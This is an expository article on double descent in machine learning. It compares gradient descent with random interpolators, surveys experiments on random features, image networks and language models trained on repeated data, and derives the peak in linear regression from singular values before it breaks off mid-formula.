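# Double descent, and why gradient descent and random sampling generalise differently

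## What double descent is, and two ways to choose a model that fits

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Statistics textbooks long described only the first fall and the climb. The second fall attracts attention because many modern neural networks are past the peak. They have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, yet they predict well.

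A model of that size can fit the same data in many ways, some of which are useless on new cases. In practice, gradient descent, the standard training method, selects the fit. The natural comparison is to select one at random, and a common claim is that the second fall in error would then disappear.

### Fitting a curve to points

Suppose we want to predict a number y from a number x, using n known pairs (x, y) as training examples. If the model is a polynomial of degree d, its parameters are the d + 1 coefficients. The *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions the model can represent as its parameters vary, which in this case is every polynomial of degree d or lower. A *learning rule* is a procedure that uses the training data to pick one function from the class. Least squares, for example, picks the polynomial h with the smallest average squared difference between its predictions and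 the true values, (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². That average is the *training error*. The *test error* is the same average over new examples from the same source, and a model generalises well when its test error is low. When y is a category instead of a number, error usually means the share of wrong answers.

*Interpolation* means fitting every training example exactly or, in classification, reaching zero training error. Given n points at different values of x, a polynomial with n coefficients can interpolate them with exactly one choice of coefficients. This number of coefficients is the *interpolation threshold*. A polynomial with more than n coefficients is *overparameterised*, and infinitely many choices of its coefficients interpolate the points.

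*Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 blog post by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, introduces the subject with this picture. The points come from a cubic with some noise added to each y. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic predicts very well. As the degree rises further, predictions get worse, and they are terrible when the polynomial has just enough freedom to pass through every noisy point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent also passes through every point, but it stays close to the true cubic between them.

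### The U-shaped curve and what lies beyond it

The classical account explains the first part of this story as a trade-off between two sources of error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that arises when a model class is too simple to express the true relationship. Variance is the error that arises because the fitted curve would change noticeably with a different training sample. Enlarging the class lowers bias and raises variance, so test error traces a U, and the practitioner looks for the model size at the bottom. In their standard textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman concluded that a model with zero training error has overfitted and will typically predict poorly.

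In *Double Descent Demystified*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) study the bias-variance tradeoff past the point where textbooks stopped. Their true function is y = 2x + cos(25x), a rising line with a fast ripple, and they increase the number of parameters from 1 to 200. With one parameter, the model misses the ripple. Near the threshold, it reproduces the training points but swings wildly between them, in ways that depend on which points were sampled, so bias is small and variance diverges. Beyond the threshold, the fit remains exact and bias remains small, but the swings shrink and variance falls again, contrary to the U-shaped curve. They attribute this to the fitting procedure, which favours solutions with small coefficients.

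Double descent is common but not universal. Schaeffer and colleagues note that some combinations of data and model show one descent, and others show three or more.

### Older than its name

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the name in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2019. They drew the U and the second descent as a single curve, and reported it for linear models built on random features, for small neural networks and for ensembles of decision trees. They suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked it because classical statistics mostly worked with small, fixed sets of features. When statisticians used richer classes, they nearly always added regularisation, a penalty or constraint that discourages extreme fits. Regularisation can flatten the peak,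 as can stopping training early.

Earlier researchers had already noticed double descent. In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a 2020 letter to the same journal, Loog, Viering and colleagues point to Vallet and colleagues, who in 1989 showed the pattern on artificial data for classifiers trained by linear regression. Those curves plotted error against the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the pattern depends on the ratio of the two. In 1990, Opper and colleagues showed theoretically that in certain settings, as the model size goes to infinity, the error improves as soon as the ratio moves away from one. In 2000, Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

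The peak is not universal. According to the same letter, linear support vector machines and a closely related rule, the perceptron of maximal stability, showed no peak in some of this early work. Both choose a boundary that keeps the training points at a distance. They only have to put each point on the correct side, which can leave a choice of boundaries where an exact numerical fit would leave no choice.

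### Gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from initial parameters that are usually random and small. It computes the gradient of the training loss, which is the direction in parameter space that increases the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the training loss and η is the step size. It repeats this many thousands of times, until the loss is close to zero or the practitioner stops it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version commonly used for neural networks, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

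No step in this procedure refers to simplicity, smoothness or test error. But when many parameter settings fit the data, the starting point and the path determine which one the procedure reaches, and the result can be systematically of one kind. A learning rule's tendency to reach some fits rather than other equally good ones, when the objective doesn't specify which, is called *implicit bias*. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a widespread belief that this tendency explains much of why networks generalise. For the polynomial, gradient descent on the coefficients, starting from zero, ends at the *minimum-norm fit*, the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters.

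Whether that preference helps depends on how one writes the model down. Nakkiran and colleagues built their degree-1,000 curve from Legendre polynomials, a standard set in which the low-degree members are larger. A larger polynomial needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect, so a rule that keeps coefficients small favours low degrees. When a reader of the post rescaled the polynomials to equal size, the high-degree fit overfitted badly. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the scaling matters, but added that the new curve was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, and that its test error remained far below that of the degree-20 fit near the peak. So the second descent still occurred in this example, but the close match to the true cubic depended a good deal on how the polynomials were scaled.

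### Three meanings of "at random"

People who ask what a random choice would do in place of gradient descent may have any of three procedures in mind.

One way to choose a model is *uniformly over functions*, where every function that fits the training data is equally likely. For example, ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label. If the class contains every possible labelling, 100 training examples fix 100 of the labels and leave 2⁹²⁴ functions that fit. A function picked uniformly from these is equally likely to give either label on each of the 924 remaining inputs, so its error there averages 50%, however regular the true rule is. Adding parameters doesn't change this, because the class already contains every labelling. For real-valued functions, "uniformly" doesn't specify a single distribution.

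Another way is to draw the parameters at random, conditioned on an exact fit. This needs a *prior*, the distribution of the parameters before seeing the data, such as every weight being uniform between −1 and 1. *Guess and check* draws a full setting of the parameters from the prior and tests it on the training data, repeating until a setting fits. For numerical labels, an exact fit has probability zero, so the test allows a tiny tolerance; *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) used a training loss of 0.01 in one experiment. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, point out that this is equivalent to a single draw from the *posterior*, the prior conditioned on the training data. A model obtained this way, or by an equivalent sampler, is a *random interpolator*.

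Guess and check is simple but impractical at scale. If one draw in a million fits, the procedure takes a million draws on average, and fits quickly become rarer as training examples are added. The procedure is still useful as a control. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, call it the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it accepts any setting that fits, regardless of simplicity. It is still biased towards some functions, because far more parameter settings compute those functions than others. This preference, which remains when one draws the parameters at random and uses no optimiser, is called *architectural bias*.

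The last is to draw from a *posterior that allows for noise*. Each setting gets a weight equal to its prior probability times a factor that shrinks as its training error grows. With squared error and a noise level σ, the factor is exp(−Σ(h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²/2σ²), and these weights give the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the noise is Gaussian. As σ goes to zero, the draw approaches guess and check. At any larger σ, it can pass near the training points without going through them, so it doesn't have to reproduce wrong labels. Bayesian practice often averages the predictions of many such draws. Alexander and colleagues rightly keep this average separate from guess and check, because an average of many curves can be much smoother than any of them.

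A uniform pick over all functions gives no information about new inputs, at any size. A noise-tolerant posterior need not fit the data exactly, so it can avoid the peak in a way that an interpolating rule cannot. The effect of size on guess and check is disputed, and a larger model can help or hurt even within one family of models. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices stands in for a network. Under their assumptions, they proved that the random interpolator gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a draw that ignores the data, and that it gets better as the number of matrices grows.

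### The claim under test

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues dispute the belief, which they describe as common, that overparameterised networks need the optimiser's implicit regularisation to generalise. Their alternative, now known as the *volume hypothesis*, is that among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that generalise poorly.

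The belief they reject, that only a rule with a preference can improve as the class grows, has a good argument behind it, and the polynomial is its strongest case. Every fit in a smaller class is also in the larger one, with the extra coefficients set to zero, so growth never removes a good fit, but it adds many others. With p coefficients and n points, there are p − n independent directions in which the coefficients can change while the curve still passes through every point, and each such change bends the curve somewhere between the points. A random pick lands at an arbitrary position along all of these directions, so the more of them there are, the further a typical pick should stray from the truth and the higher its test error should be. A rule that prefers the smallest sum of squared coefficients should instead benefit from growth, because the smallest sum available in a larger class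 is lower or equal, and Belkin and colleagues argue that these smaller-norm fits are smoother and closer to the regularities in real data.

Chen and El Alaoui (2026) prove in *How abundant are good interpolators?* that, for a family of linear classifiers, all but an exponentially small fraction of the interpolating ones perform about equally well. In their numerical comparison, gradient descent outperforms this majority when the model is heavily overparameterised.

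The weak step in the argument is the inference that more bad fits make a random pick worse. The chance of drawing a bad fit depends on the prior and on how much of the parameter space each function occupies, so the number of bad fits does not determine it. A larger network also has more ways to represent the good functions. Madhow and Wang show that one small network that explains the data corresponds to an exponentially large volume of parameter settings in a bigger network, all computing nearly the same function. From this they derive a bound on the random interpolator's error. For noiseless data, the bound is proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors, where w and d are the width and depth of the small network and W and D are those of the large one. A random pick therefore generalises once n is large. The bound does not prove a second descent, because it grows with W and D. The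 claim is therefore more plausible as a denial that random picks improve with size than as a denial that they generalise at a given size.

The best-known guarantees in classical learning theory rest on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. The review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* explains that these guarantees are worst-case bounds that hold for any rule that selects a model from the class. They apply equally to gradient descent and to guess and check, so they cannot show whether the two generalise differently.

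The peak and the second descent therefore need separate explanations. At the polynomial's threshold, where the peak occurs, only one curve fits the data, so every interpolating rule must return it. In the second descent, many curves fit, so different rules can return different curves.

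## Double descent measured in model size, data and training time

Some of the experiments that made double descent well known involve no gradient descent at all, and the peak appears in them too.

### The curve without gradient descent

Belkin and colleagues began with random Fourier features, a model between a polynomial and a neural network. Its prediction is a weighted sum of N waves, h(x) = Σ aₖ exp(i⟨vₖ, x⟩), where each vₖ sets the direction and frequency of one wave. The vₖ are drawn at random and then held fixed, so fitting the weights aₖ is ordinary linear regression. When N exceeded the number of examples n, they computed the minimum-norm fit directly, without gradient steps.

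On 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, test error followed the U and then peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had no predictive ability as a classifier. With more features, the error dropped below the bottom of the U, and the model with infinitely many features did better than every finite one. The error curve had the same shape for photographs, house numbers, speech recordings and newsgroup posts. The norm of the weights also peaked at the threshold and fell beyond it. In a small example with ten data points and 40 piecewise-linear features, the fitted curve is jagged and has a scaled norm of about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve is much smoother and the norm is about 159.

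Belkin and colleagues then used SGD to train all the weights of networks with one hidden layer. The networks had to fit ten numbers for each of 4,000 digits, or 40,000 in total, and the threshold matched this count, falling at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. The curve is harder to see than with random features, because SGD often gets stuck when training small networks, and the resulting scatter can hide the peak. To reduce the scatter, they started each network below the threshold with the weights of a smaller trained one. Without this step the results varied more, but the double descent was still clear.

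Belkin and colleagues also reported the pattern for decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, and with enough end points, or leaves, it can fit every training example. They enlarged the model by allowing more leaves up to the threshold, then by averaging the predictions of more and more trees. They did something similar with boosting, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They added trees until the fit was exact, then averaged several such collections. Test error peaked and fell again in both cases. But enlarging the model meant making it more flexible up to the threshold and averaging more predictions beyond it. Averaging reduces variance in any case, so these results are weaker evidence than those for random features that size alone reduces test error.

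Double descent does not require gradient descent. This doesn't tell us how a randomly chosen fit would behave, because none of these procedures picks a fit at random. The random-feature model is designed to choose the smallest-norm fit, and the forests average their trees' predictions.

### Deeper networks of growing width

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the experiment on architectures that practitioners were using in 2019. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer image networks with shortcut connections between layers), plain five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They varied the size of the image networks by scaling the number of filters in all layers together. Successive stages have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and k = 64 gives the standard ResNet18. The five-layer network at k = 64 has about 1.56 million parameters. For transformers they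 varied the embedding dimension, the length of the vector that represents each word or piece of a word.

Nakkiran and colleagues trained the image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. They trained the transformers to translate, using 160,000 German–English sentence pairs or 200,000 English–French ones. They added label noise at rates from 0 to 20%. At a rate of 10%, each training example had a 10% chance of receiving a random wrong label, which it kept throughout training.

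The training runs were unusually long, because the aim was to fit the training set completely. Runs with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter, lasted 4,000 *epochs* (passes through the training data). Runs with plain SGD on images lasted 500,000 steps, which at 128 images per step is about 1,280 epochs of CIFAR-10. The transformers trained for 80,000 steps. Most image runs had no explicit regularisation.

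When test error peaked, the peak was at about the width where training error first came close to zero. More label noise, more training examples and data augmentation, which replaces each photograph with randomly shifted and mirrored versions of itself, all moved the peak towards larger networks. These changes make the training set harder to fit, so a network has to be larger to fit it.

For random Fourier features, the peak comes where the number of features equals the number of examples. In deep networks, label noise moves the peak without changing the number of parameters or examples, so those two numbers alone can't predict where it falls.

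The basic double descent curve is easy to reproduce. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it for both a ResNet18 and a linear model, and presents the similarity as evidence that neural networks are not a special case.

### Effective model complexity

Since counting parameters fails, Nakkiran and colleagues measure a model by what its training procedure can fit. The *effective model complexity* of a procedure T is the largest number of examples on which T reaches roughly zero training error on average:

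EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

Here S is a random training set of n examples, T(S) is the model that T produces from it, and ε is a small tolerance, set at 0.1 in practice. T includes the architecture, the optimiser, the number of steps and any augmentation. The result also depends on the source of the data and how noisy its labels are.

Suppose a network trained for a given number of steps can fit at most 20,000 photographs. Its effective complexity is then 20,000. It can easily fit 2,000 photographs, is at the threshold with 20,000, and cannot fit all of 50,000. Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesise that when effective complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises it lowers test error. When the two numbers are close, raising effective complexity can lower or raise test error.

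This covers all three axes. Widening a network or training it for longer raises its effective complexity. Adding examples leaves the training procedure unchanged but gives it more to fit, so the crossing happens in the opposite direction, from more effective complexity than the data requires to less. Classical measures such as the VC dimension cannot explain this because they depend on the hypothesis class but not on the labels or the length of training, both of which move the peak.

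The hypothesis is imprecise, as its proposers admit. They have no principled way to choose ε and no definition of "well below" or "well above", so the width of the critical zone has to be found by experiment. The hypothesis also describes the second descent but doesn't explain why it happens.

The definition of effective complexity doesn't require gradient descent. Guess and check also has an effective complexity, which is the largest number of examples that some setting of the parameters can usually fit. Read literally, the hypothesis therefore predicts that random interpolators also improve with size beyond the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only gradient-based training. Alexander and colleagues proved that random interpolators in matrix factorisation get worse as the matrices get wider, which suggests that the literal reading is too broad.

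### When more data raises the error

More training data normally helps, but it may not near the threshold. Adding examples lowers the curve of test error against model size overall, but it also moves the peak to the right, so a model that was well past the old peak can end up at the new one.

For the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran and colleagues found a range of widths in which the two effects cancelled out, so that even four times as many images brought no improvement. In translation, the shift sometimes outweighed the other effect, and at some sizes transformers trained on 18,000 sentences predicted worse than those trained on 4,000. Much smaller and much larger models did benefit from extra data. When training stopped at the best moment, they saw no case in which more data hurt, though they knew of no reason why it couldn't happen.

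Double descent also occurs in models other than deep networks. With random Fourier features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, error peaked exactly where the number of features equalled the number of examples, so changing either number could take the model through the peak. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in linear regression, where a sharp rise in variance near this threshold causes the peak.

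### Longer training

*Epoch-wise* double descent appears in a single network as it trains. Nakkiran and colleagues showed it with ResNet18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. In narrow networks, which never came close to fitting the training data, test error fell throughout training. Medium-sized networks could only just fit the data by the end, and their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early would have given a lower error. In wide networks, test error fell, rose around the time that training error approached zero, and then fell again.

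The pattern held with Adam, SGD and SGD with momentum, each under three step-size schedules. In some runs with 10% noise, the final test error was lower than its first minimum. Stopping as soon as test error started to rise, as is usually advised, would have given a worse model in those runs.

Stopping training at the best epoch usually removed the peak in test error over model size as well. That fits the hypothesis, since training that stops before fitting the data stays below the threshold. The exception was the ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, which still showed double descent over width with each network stopped at its best epoch.

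Effective complexity explains little of what happens inside a network as it crosses the threshold, and later researchers have offered more specific explanations of the epoch-wise curve. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) summarises several. In one, the curve arises because the network learns some useful features slowly. In another, different parts of the network go through their own bias-variance trade-offs at different times, and the overlap produces the bump. Its proponents weakened the bump by giving different layers different learning rates. This is decent evidence for the idea, because whether the network has enough capacity to fit the data would not depend on the relative speeds of its layers.

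*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) compares the same large classifiers of simulated particle collisions on two training sets. Test loss showed epoch-wise double descent with 7 million events in their natural, very unequal proportions, but not with 800,000 events divided evenly among four classes. The suggested explanation is again that imbalance changes how fast a network learns individual features. However, the first set is also almost nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance.

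Diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise from it, fit the complexity account less well. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), the test loss of models above a certain width fell to a first minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose, and fell again much later. The first fall and the rise were almost identical at all these widths, but the second fall was steeper in wider models. If test loss peaked when a model became able to fit its data, one would expect it to peak sooner in wider models.

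### How much of the peak is label noise

Nakkiran and colleagues saw every form of double descent most strongly when the labels were noisy. Their results with clean labels are more mixed, as the table shows.

| Task and network | Label noise | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network, SGD | 0% | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, five-layer network, SGD | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
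| CIFAR-10, five-layer network, Adam | 0% | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | 0% | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 15%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 0% | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18, Adam | 10%, 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, five-layer network, SGD | 0% | yes | no |
| Translation, transformer, Adam | 0% | yes | no |

For the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, removing the label noise flattened the peak into a plateau, where widening the network did not improve it. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, there was a peak over model size even without added noise. The peak over training time, however, appeared only in settings with label noise.

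The third row bears on the optimiser's effect. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs without augmentation, the five-layer network showed a peak under Adam and none under SGD. But the Adam runs were about three times as long, so the difference could come from the optimiser or the training time.

It is less obvious why a peak should remain when all the labels are right. Nakkiran and colleagues think noise stands in for a more general problem, a mismatch between the true pattern and what the model can easily represent. They ask the reader to imagine wrong labels that come from a fixed rule too intricate for the network to learn, instead of from chance. An ideal predictor would lose no accuracy because it could undo the rule, but the labels would be effectively random for the network, so the same peak would appear. This is a thought experiment, but it is consistent with the table. A hundred categories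 are harder to tell apart than ten, so a network that only just fits CIFAR-100 has to distort the function it learns more than one that only just fits CIFAR-10.

Later work broadly agrees. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) again finds that label noise makes the peak stronger and shifts it towards larger models, and that a peak does not always appear at the threshold. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) finds that during training the network learns to represent correctly and wrongly labelled examples differently. The network still fits the wrong labels, but they do little harm to its predictions on other examples. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*.

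### Why a single pass may never reach the threshold

Developers have often trained large language models with roughly one pass through an enormous body of text, which avoids the question of double descent. The model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The loss on a batch the model has not yet trained on is in effect a test loss, so it could approach zero only if the model could predict unseen text almost perfectly.

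The model would not have the capacity to memorise the text anyway. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity by training transformers on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them. As the training sets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They cite a language model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store about 29 billion bits. Even if each token carried only one bit that general knowledge of the language could not supply, memorising the text would take about 500 times the model's capacity.

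The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter doesn't hold for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gets only about 0.8 for some very small transformers, and Morris and colleagues describe their own figure as a lower bound, since gradient descent may miss better solutions. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a parameter stored as a 16-bit number cannot hold more than 16 bits, and even at that limit the text would be more than a hundred times too large.

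A model in this position stays on the left-hand side of the curve, before the peak, where a larger model is better. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests ordinary training practices such as early stopping as the reason. The size of the training set is probably at least as important a reason. Belkin and colleagues made the same point about images in 2018. ImageNet has about a million photographs in a thousand categories, so they estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to fit it exactly, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time.

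### Language models that reread their data

The argument fails when a model is trained on the same text many times, and it can fail for part of the training data even when it holds for the whole. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each, drawing most of the text only once and repeating a small subset many times. Repeating the subset a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny subset very many times, but the damage in between was surprisingly large. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up a tenth of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed almost as badly as one with 340 million. The damage was greatest roughly when the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, so the model seems to have crossed a threshold for that subset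 alone.

Hernandez and colleagues also produced the full double descent curve over training time. When 90% of the tokens were repeats, test loss fell, rose and fell again. When 50% were repeats, the loss levelled off for a long period instead of rising. The 90% runs also received 10 billion tokens of fresh text during training, which may have contributed to the second fall.

Morris and colleagues found the peak when they varied the amount of training data, using carefully deduplicated web text. Test loss got worse as the amount of text approached the model's capacity in bits, then dropped rapidly once the text exceeded that capacity. They tentatively suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. This is good evidence that the peak occurs in language models, but the recovery came from adding text, so it doesn't show that a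 larger model trained on the same text would also recover.

Two later studies looked for that recovery more directly. Fraij and Dauncey (2025), in *Double Descent as a Lens for Sample Efficiency*, trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 epochs on about 302,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Some models predicted the next token, and others, called discrete diffusion models, filled in masked tokens. A peak in test loss over model size appeared after about 21 epochs for the next-token models, at an embedding dimension of about 400, and after about 33 epochs for the diffusion models, at about 600. Beyond the peak, the loss stayed high for both kinds of model, with no pronounced second descent. With early stopping, there was no peak. Fraij and Dauncey suggest that the strong second descent seen in image classification may not carry over to language modelling.

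One very small text is weak evidence for that conclusion. They also identified the threshold by the peak in test loss rather than the point where training loss reached zero, so it is uncertain how completely the larger models had fitted the data. The translation transformers of Nakkiran and colleagues did show double descent over model size, so using transformers or text does not by itself prevent it.

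Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked on a larger scale because they expect developers to run short of new text before they run short of computing power. They trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 to 100 million tokens, for 11 to 101 epochs depending on the amount of text. Validation loss, measured on held-out text, reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose while training loss kept falling. They also trained models with 11 to 680 million parameters for 40 epochs on 100 million tokens. The largest models reached their minimum validation loss after about 6 epochs and the smallest after about 21. Larger models generally had lower minimum losses, so a developer who stops training at the minimum would see steady improvement with size and no peak.

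Yang and colleagues report a U-shaped curve over training time, with no second descent. Their runs were far shorter than the 4,000 epochs used by Nakkiran and colleagues, so a second descent might have appeared with longer training. Language models trained only on repeated text may equally have no second descent in practice. The runs by Hernandez and colleagues that did show a second descent all included some new text.

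There is even less evidence about frontier models. The largest model that any of these groups trained had about 1.5 billion parameters. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their results to models with hundreds of billions of parameters and predicted noticeable damage from repeating data only twice. They assumed a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens and expected less damage in practice, because developers train large models on more tokens than that. There appear to be no public measurements of whether a frontier model crosses the threshold, either for its whole training set or for a repeated part of it.

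## Why test error peaks when a model can only just fit its data

Effective model complexity identifies where test error peaks but doesn't explain why. For linear regression, some short algebra explains the peak, and the derivation doesn't depend on the method used to find the fit.

### A small error divided by a smaller number

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and there are two training examples, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Their correct labels are 1 and 1.1, but the second is recorded as 1.2. A linear model with two coefficients can fit both labels in only one way. The first example forces the first coefficient to be 1, and the second example then forces the other coefficient to be 2 instead of 1. At the new point (0, 1), the model predicts 2 instead of 1, so an error of 0.1 in one label has caused an error of 1 in the prediction.

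This happens because the two examples differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so the second coefficient has to change enough to produce the whole label error from that difference. If the second example were (1, 0.01) and its label were still 0.1 too high, the second coefficient would be 11 and the prediction would be off by 10.

In the general case, let X be the *data matrix*, with a row for each of the n examples and a column for each of the p features. The *singular value decomposition* splits X into separate directions. Each direction r has a unit vector vᵣ in the space of features, a unit vector uᵣ with one entry per training example, and a *singular value* sᵣ, which measures how much the training examples vary along vᵣ. In the two-example case, the smaller singular value is about 0.07, and it drops to about 0.007 when the 0.1 is changed to 0.01.

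Schaeffer and colleagues write the training labels as y = Xβ* + e. Here β* is the set of coefficients that would predict best on new data, and e is the *residual*, the part of the labels that even those coefficients miss. Least squares estimates the coefficient along vᵣ as (uᵣ·y)/sᵣ. Substituting for y turns this into

vᵣ·β* + (uᵣ·e)/sᵣ

which is the right answer plus an error. The error is the part of the residual that lies along uᵣ, divided by the singular value. A test case x picks up this error in proportion to its own component along vᵣ, so the error in its prediction is

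Σ (1/sᵣ) (x·vᵣ) (uᵣ·e)

where the sum runs over the directions with non-zero singular values. When p is larger than n, the minimum-norm fit has a further error, because the training examples don't vary at all in some directions and the fit sets its coefficients there to zero. That further error cannot exceed the length of x times the length of β*, so it doesn't produce the peak.

### Three conditions for a peak

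Each term of the sum is a product of three factors, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the error explodes only when all three are large in the same direction:

- The training examples vary along the direction, but only slightly, so that 1/sᵣ is large.
- The residual has a large component along uᵣ, so the model learns a badly wrong coefficient.
- The test cases vary substantially along vᵣ, so the wrong coefficient affects their predictions.

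They tested this by removing one condition at a time, on synthetic data and on three public datasets about life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. To remove the first condition, they deleted singular values below a cutoff. For the second, they replaced the labels with the predictions of the best linear model, which leaves no residual. For the third, they stopped the test cases from varying along the directions with the smallest singular values. Ordinary regression showed a sharp peak on every dataset, and each change removed it.

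The residual can be random, or it can be a fixed pattern that the model class cannot represent, such as a curve when the model is a straight line. This makes precise Nakkiran and colleagues' suggestion that a mismatch between model and data can act like label noise.

### Why the smallest singular value shrinks at the threshold

Suppose there are 100 features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each example is a vector whose squared length is about 100. With so many dimensions, the first few examples point in very different directions. Together, the first 99 examples cover all but one direction. The hundredth example's squared length is, on average, 99 in the directions already covered and 1 in the remaining one. That small component is the only information the data contain about the last direction.

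Nakkiran gives an idealised version of the calculation in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. If the first 99 examples were at right angles to each other and all of length 10, every singular value would be 10. Adding a typical hundredth example would create a singular value below about 0.7. In real data the smallest singular value drops further, because the earlier examples are not at right angles to each other.

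Moving away from the threshold on either side fixes the problem. More examples add variation in the neglected direction, and more features give each example more room to differ from the others. The singular values of a Gaussian data matrix with n examples and p features lie roughly between |√p − √n| and √p + √n, a standard result used in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019). With 100 examples, the smallest singular value is therefore about 0.5 at either 90 or 110 features, close to zero at 100, and about 10 at 400.

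Features with equal variance and no special structure produce a single peak. Other designs can produce several peaks, as *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) shows for training sets enlarged by data augmentation.

### A thousand weak features

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives an exact formula for the expected test error in a model of this kind. Suppose y is a weighted sum of 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features, with no noise. The squared weights add up to 1, and each feature typically accounts for only a tiny part of y. The learner has n = 100 examples and sees p of the features, chosen at random. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1.0.

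For p up to n − 2, the expected test error of least squares is

(1 − p/1000) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))

The first factor is the variance from features the learner doesn't see. Those features are independent of the visible ones, so the visible data doesn't help predict them, and the learner can't distinguish their effect from label noise. Mitra (2019), in *Understanding overfitting peaks in generalization error*, reached the same conclusion in a similar model, where unobserved parameters increase the effective noise.

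In the second factor, the 1 accounts for the test case's own unseen features, which no learner could predict. The fraction p/(n − p − 1) comes from the singular values. If we square the prediction error from the earlier sum and average over test cases, we get the omitted variance times Σ 1/sᵣ². For Gaussian features, the expected value of Σ 1/sᵣ² is p/(n − p − 1).

| Features seen (p) | Omitted variance | Expected Σ 1/sᵣ² | Expected test error |
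|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.92 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 0.90 | 98.0 | 89.3 |

The omitted variance hardly changes over this range. Nearly all of the increase comes from the singular values.

The expected error is infinite at 99, 100 and 101 features. Any particular training set still gives a finite error, but a few sets have a singular value so close to zero that their errors make the average infinite.

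The example has no first descent, since error rises from the very first feature. While p is small, adding a feature lowers the omitted variance by 1/1000 but raises the second factor by about 1/100, so it increases the error roughly ten times as much as it reduces it. This happens because the features are chosen at random. When Belkin and colleagues instead added features in order of usefulness, in a smaller example with rapidly shrinking coefficients, the lowest error occurred with the number of features below the threshold, as the classical account would predict. The weak-features model is useful for studying the peak and what follows it, but it illustrates the classical U poorly.

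### More examples, more error

The same model shows what happens when the number of features stays at 100 and the number of examples grows. The omitted variance is now fixed at 0.9. For n above 101, the formula is the one already given. For n below 99, the expected error of the minimum-norm fit is

(p/1000) × (1 − n/p) + (1 − p/1000) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

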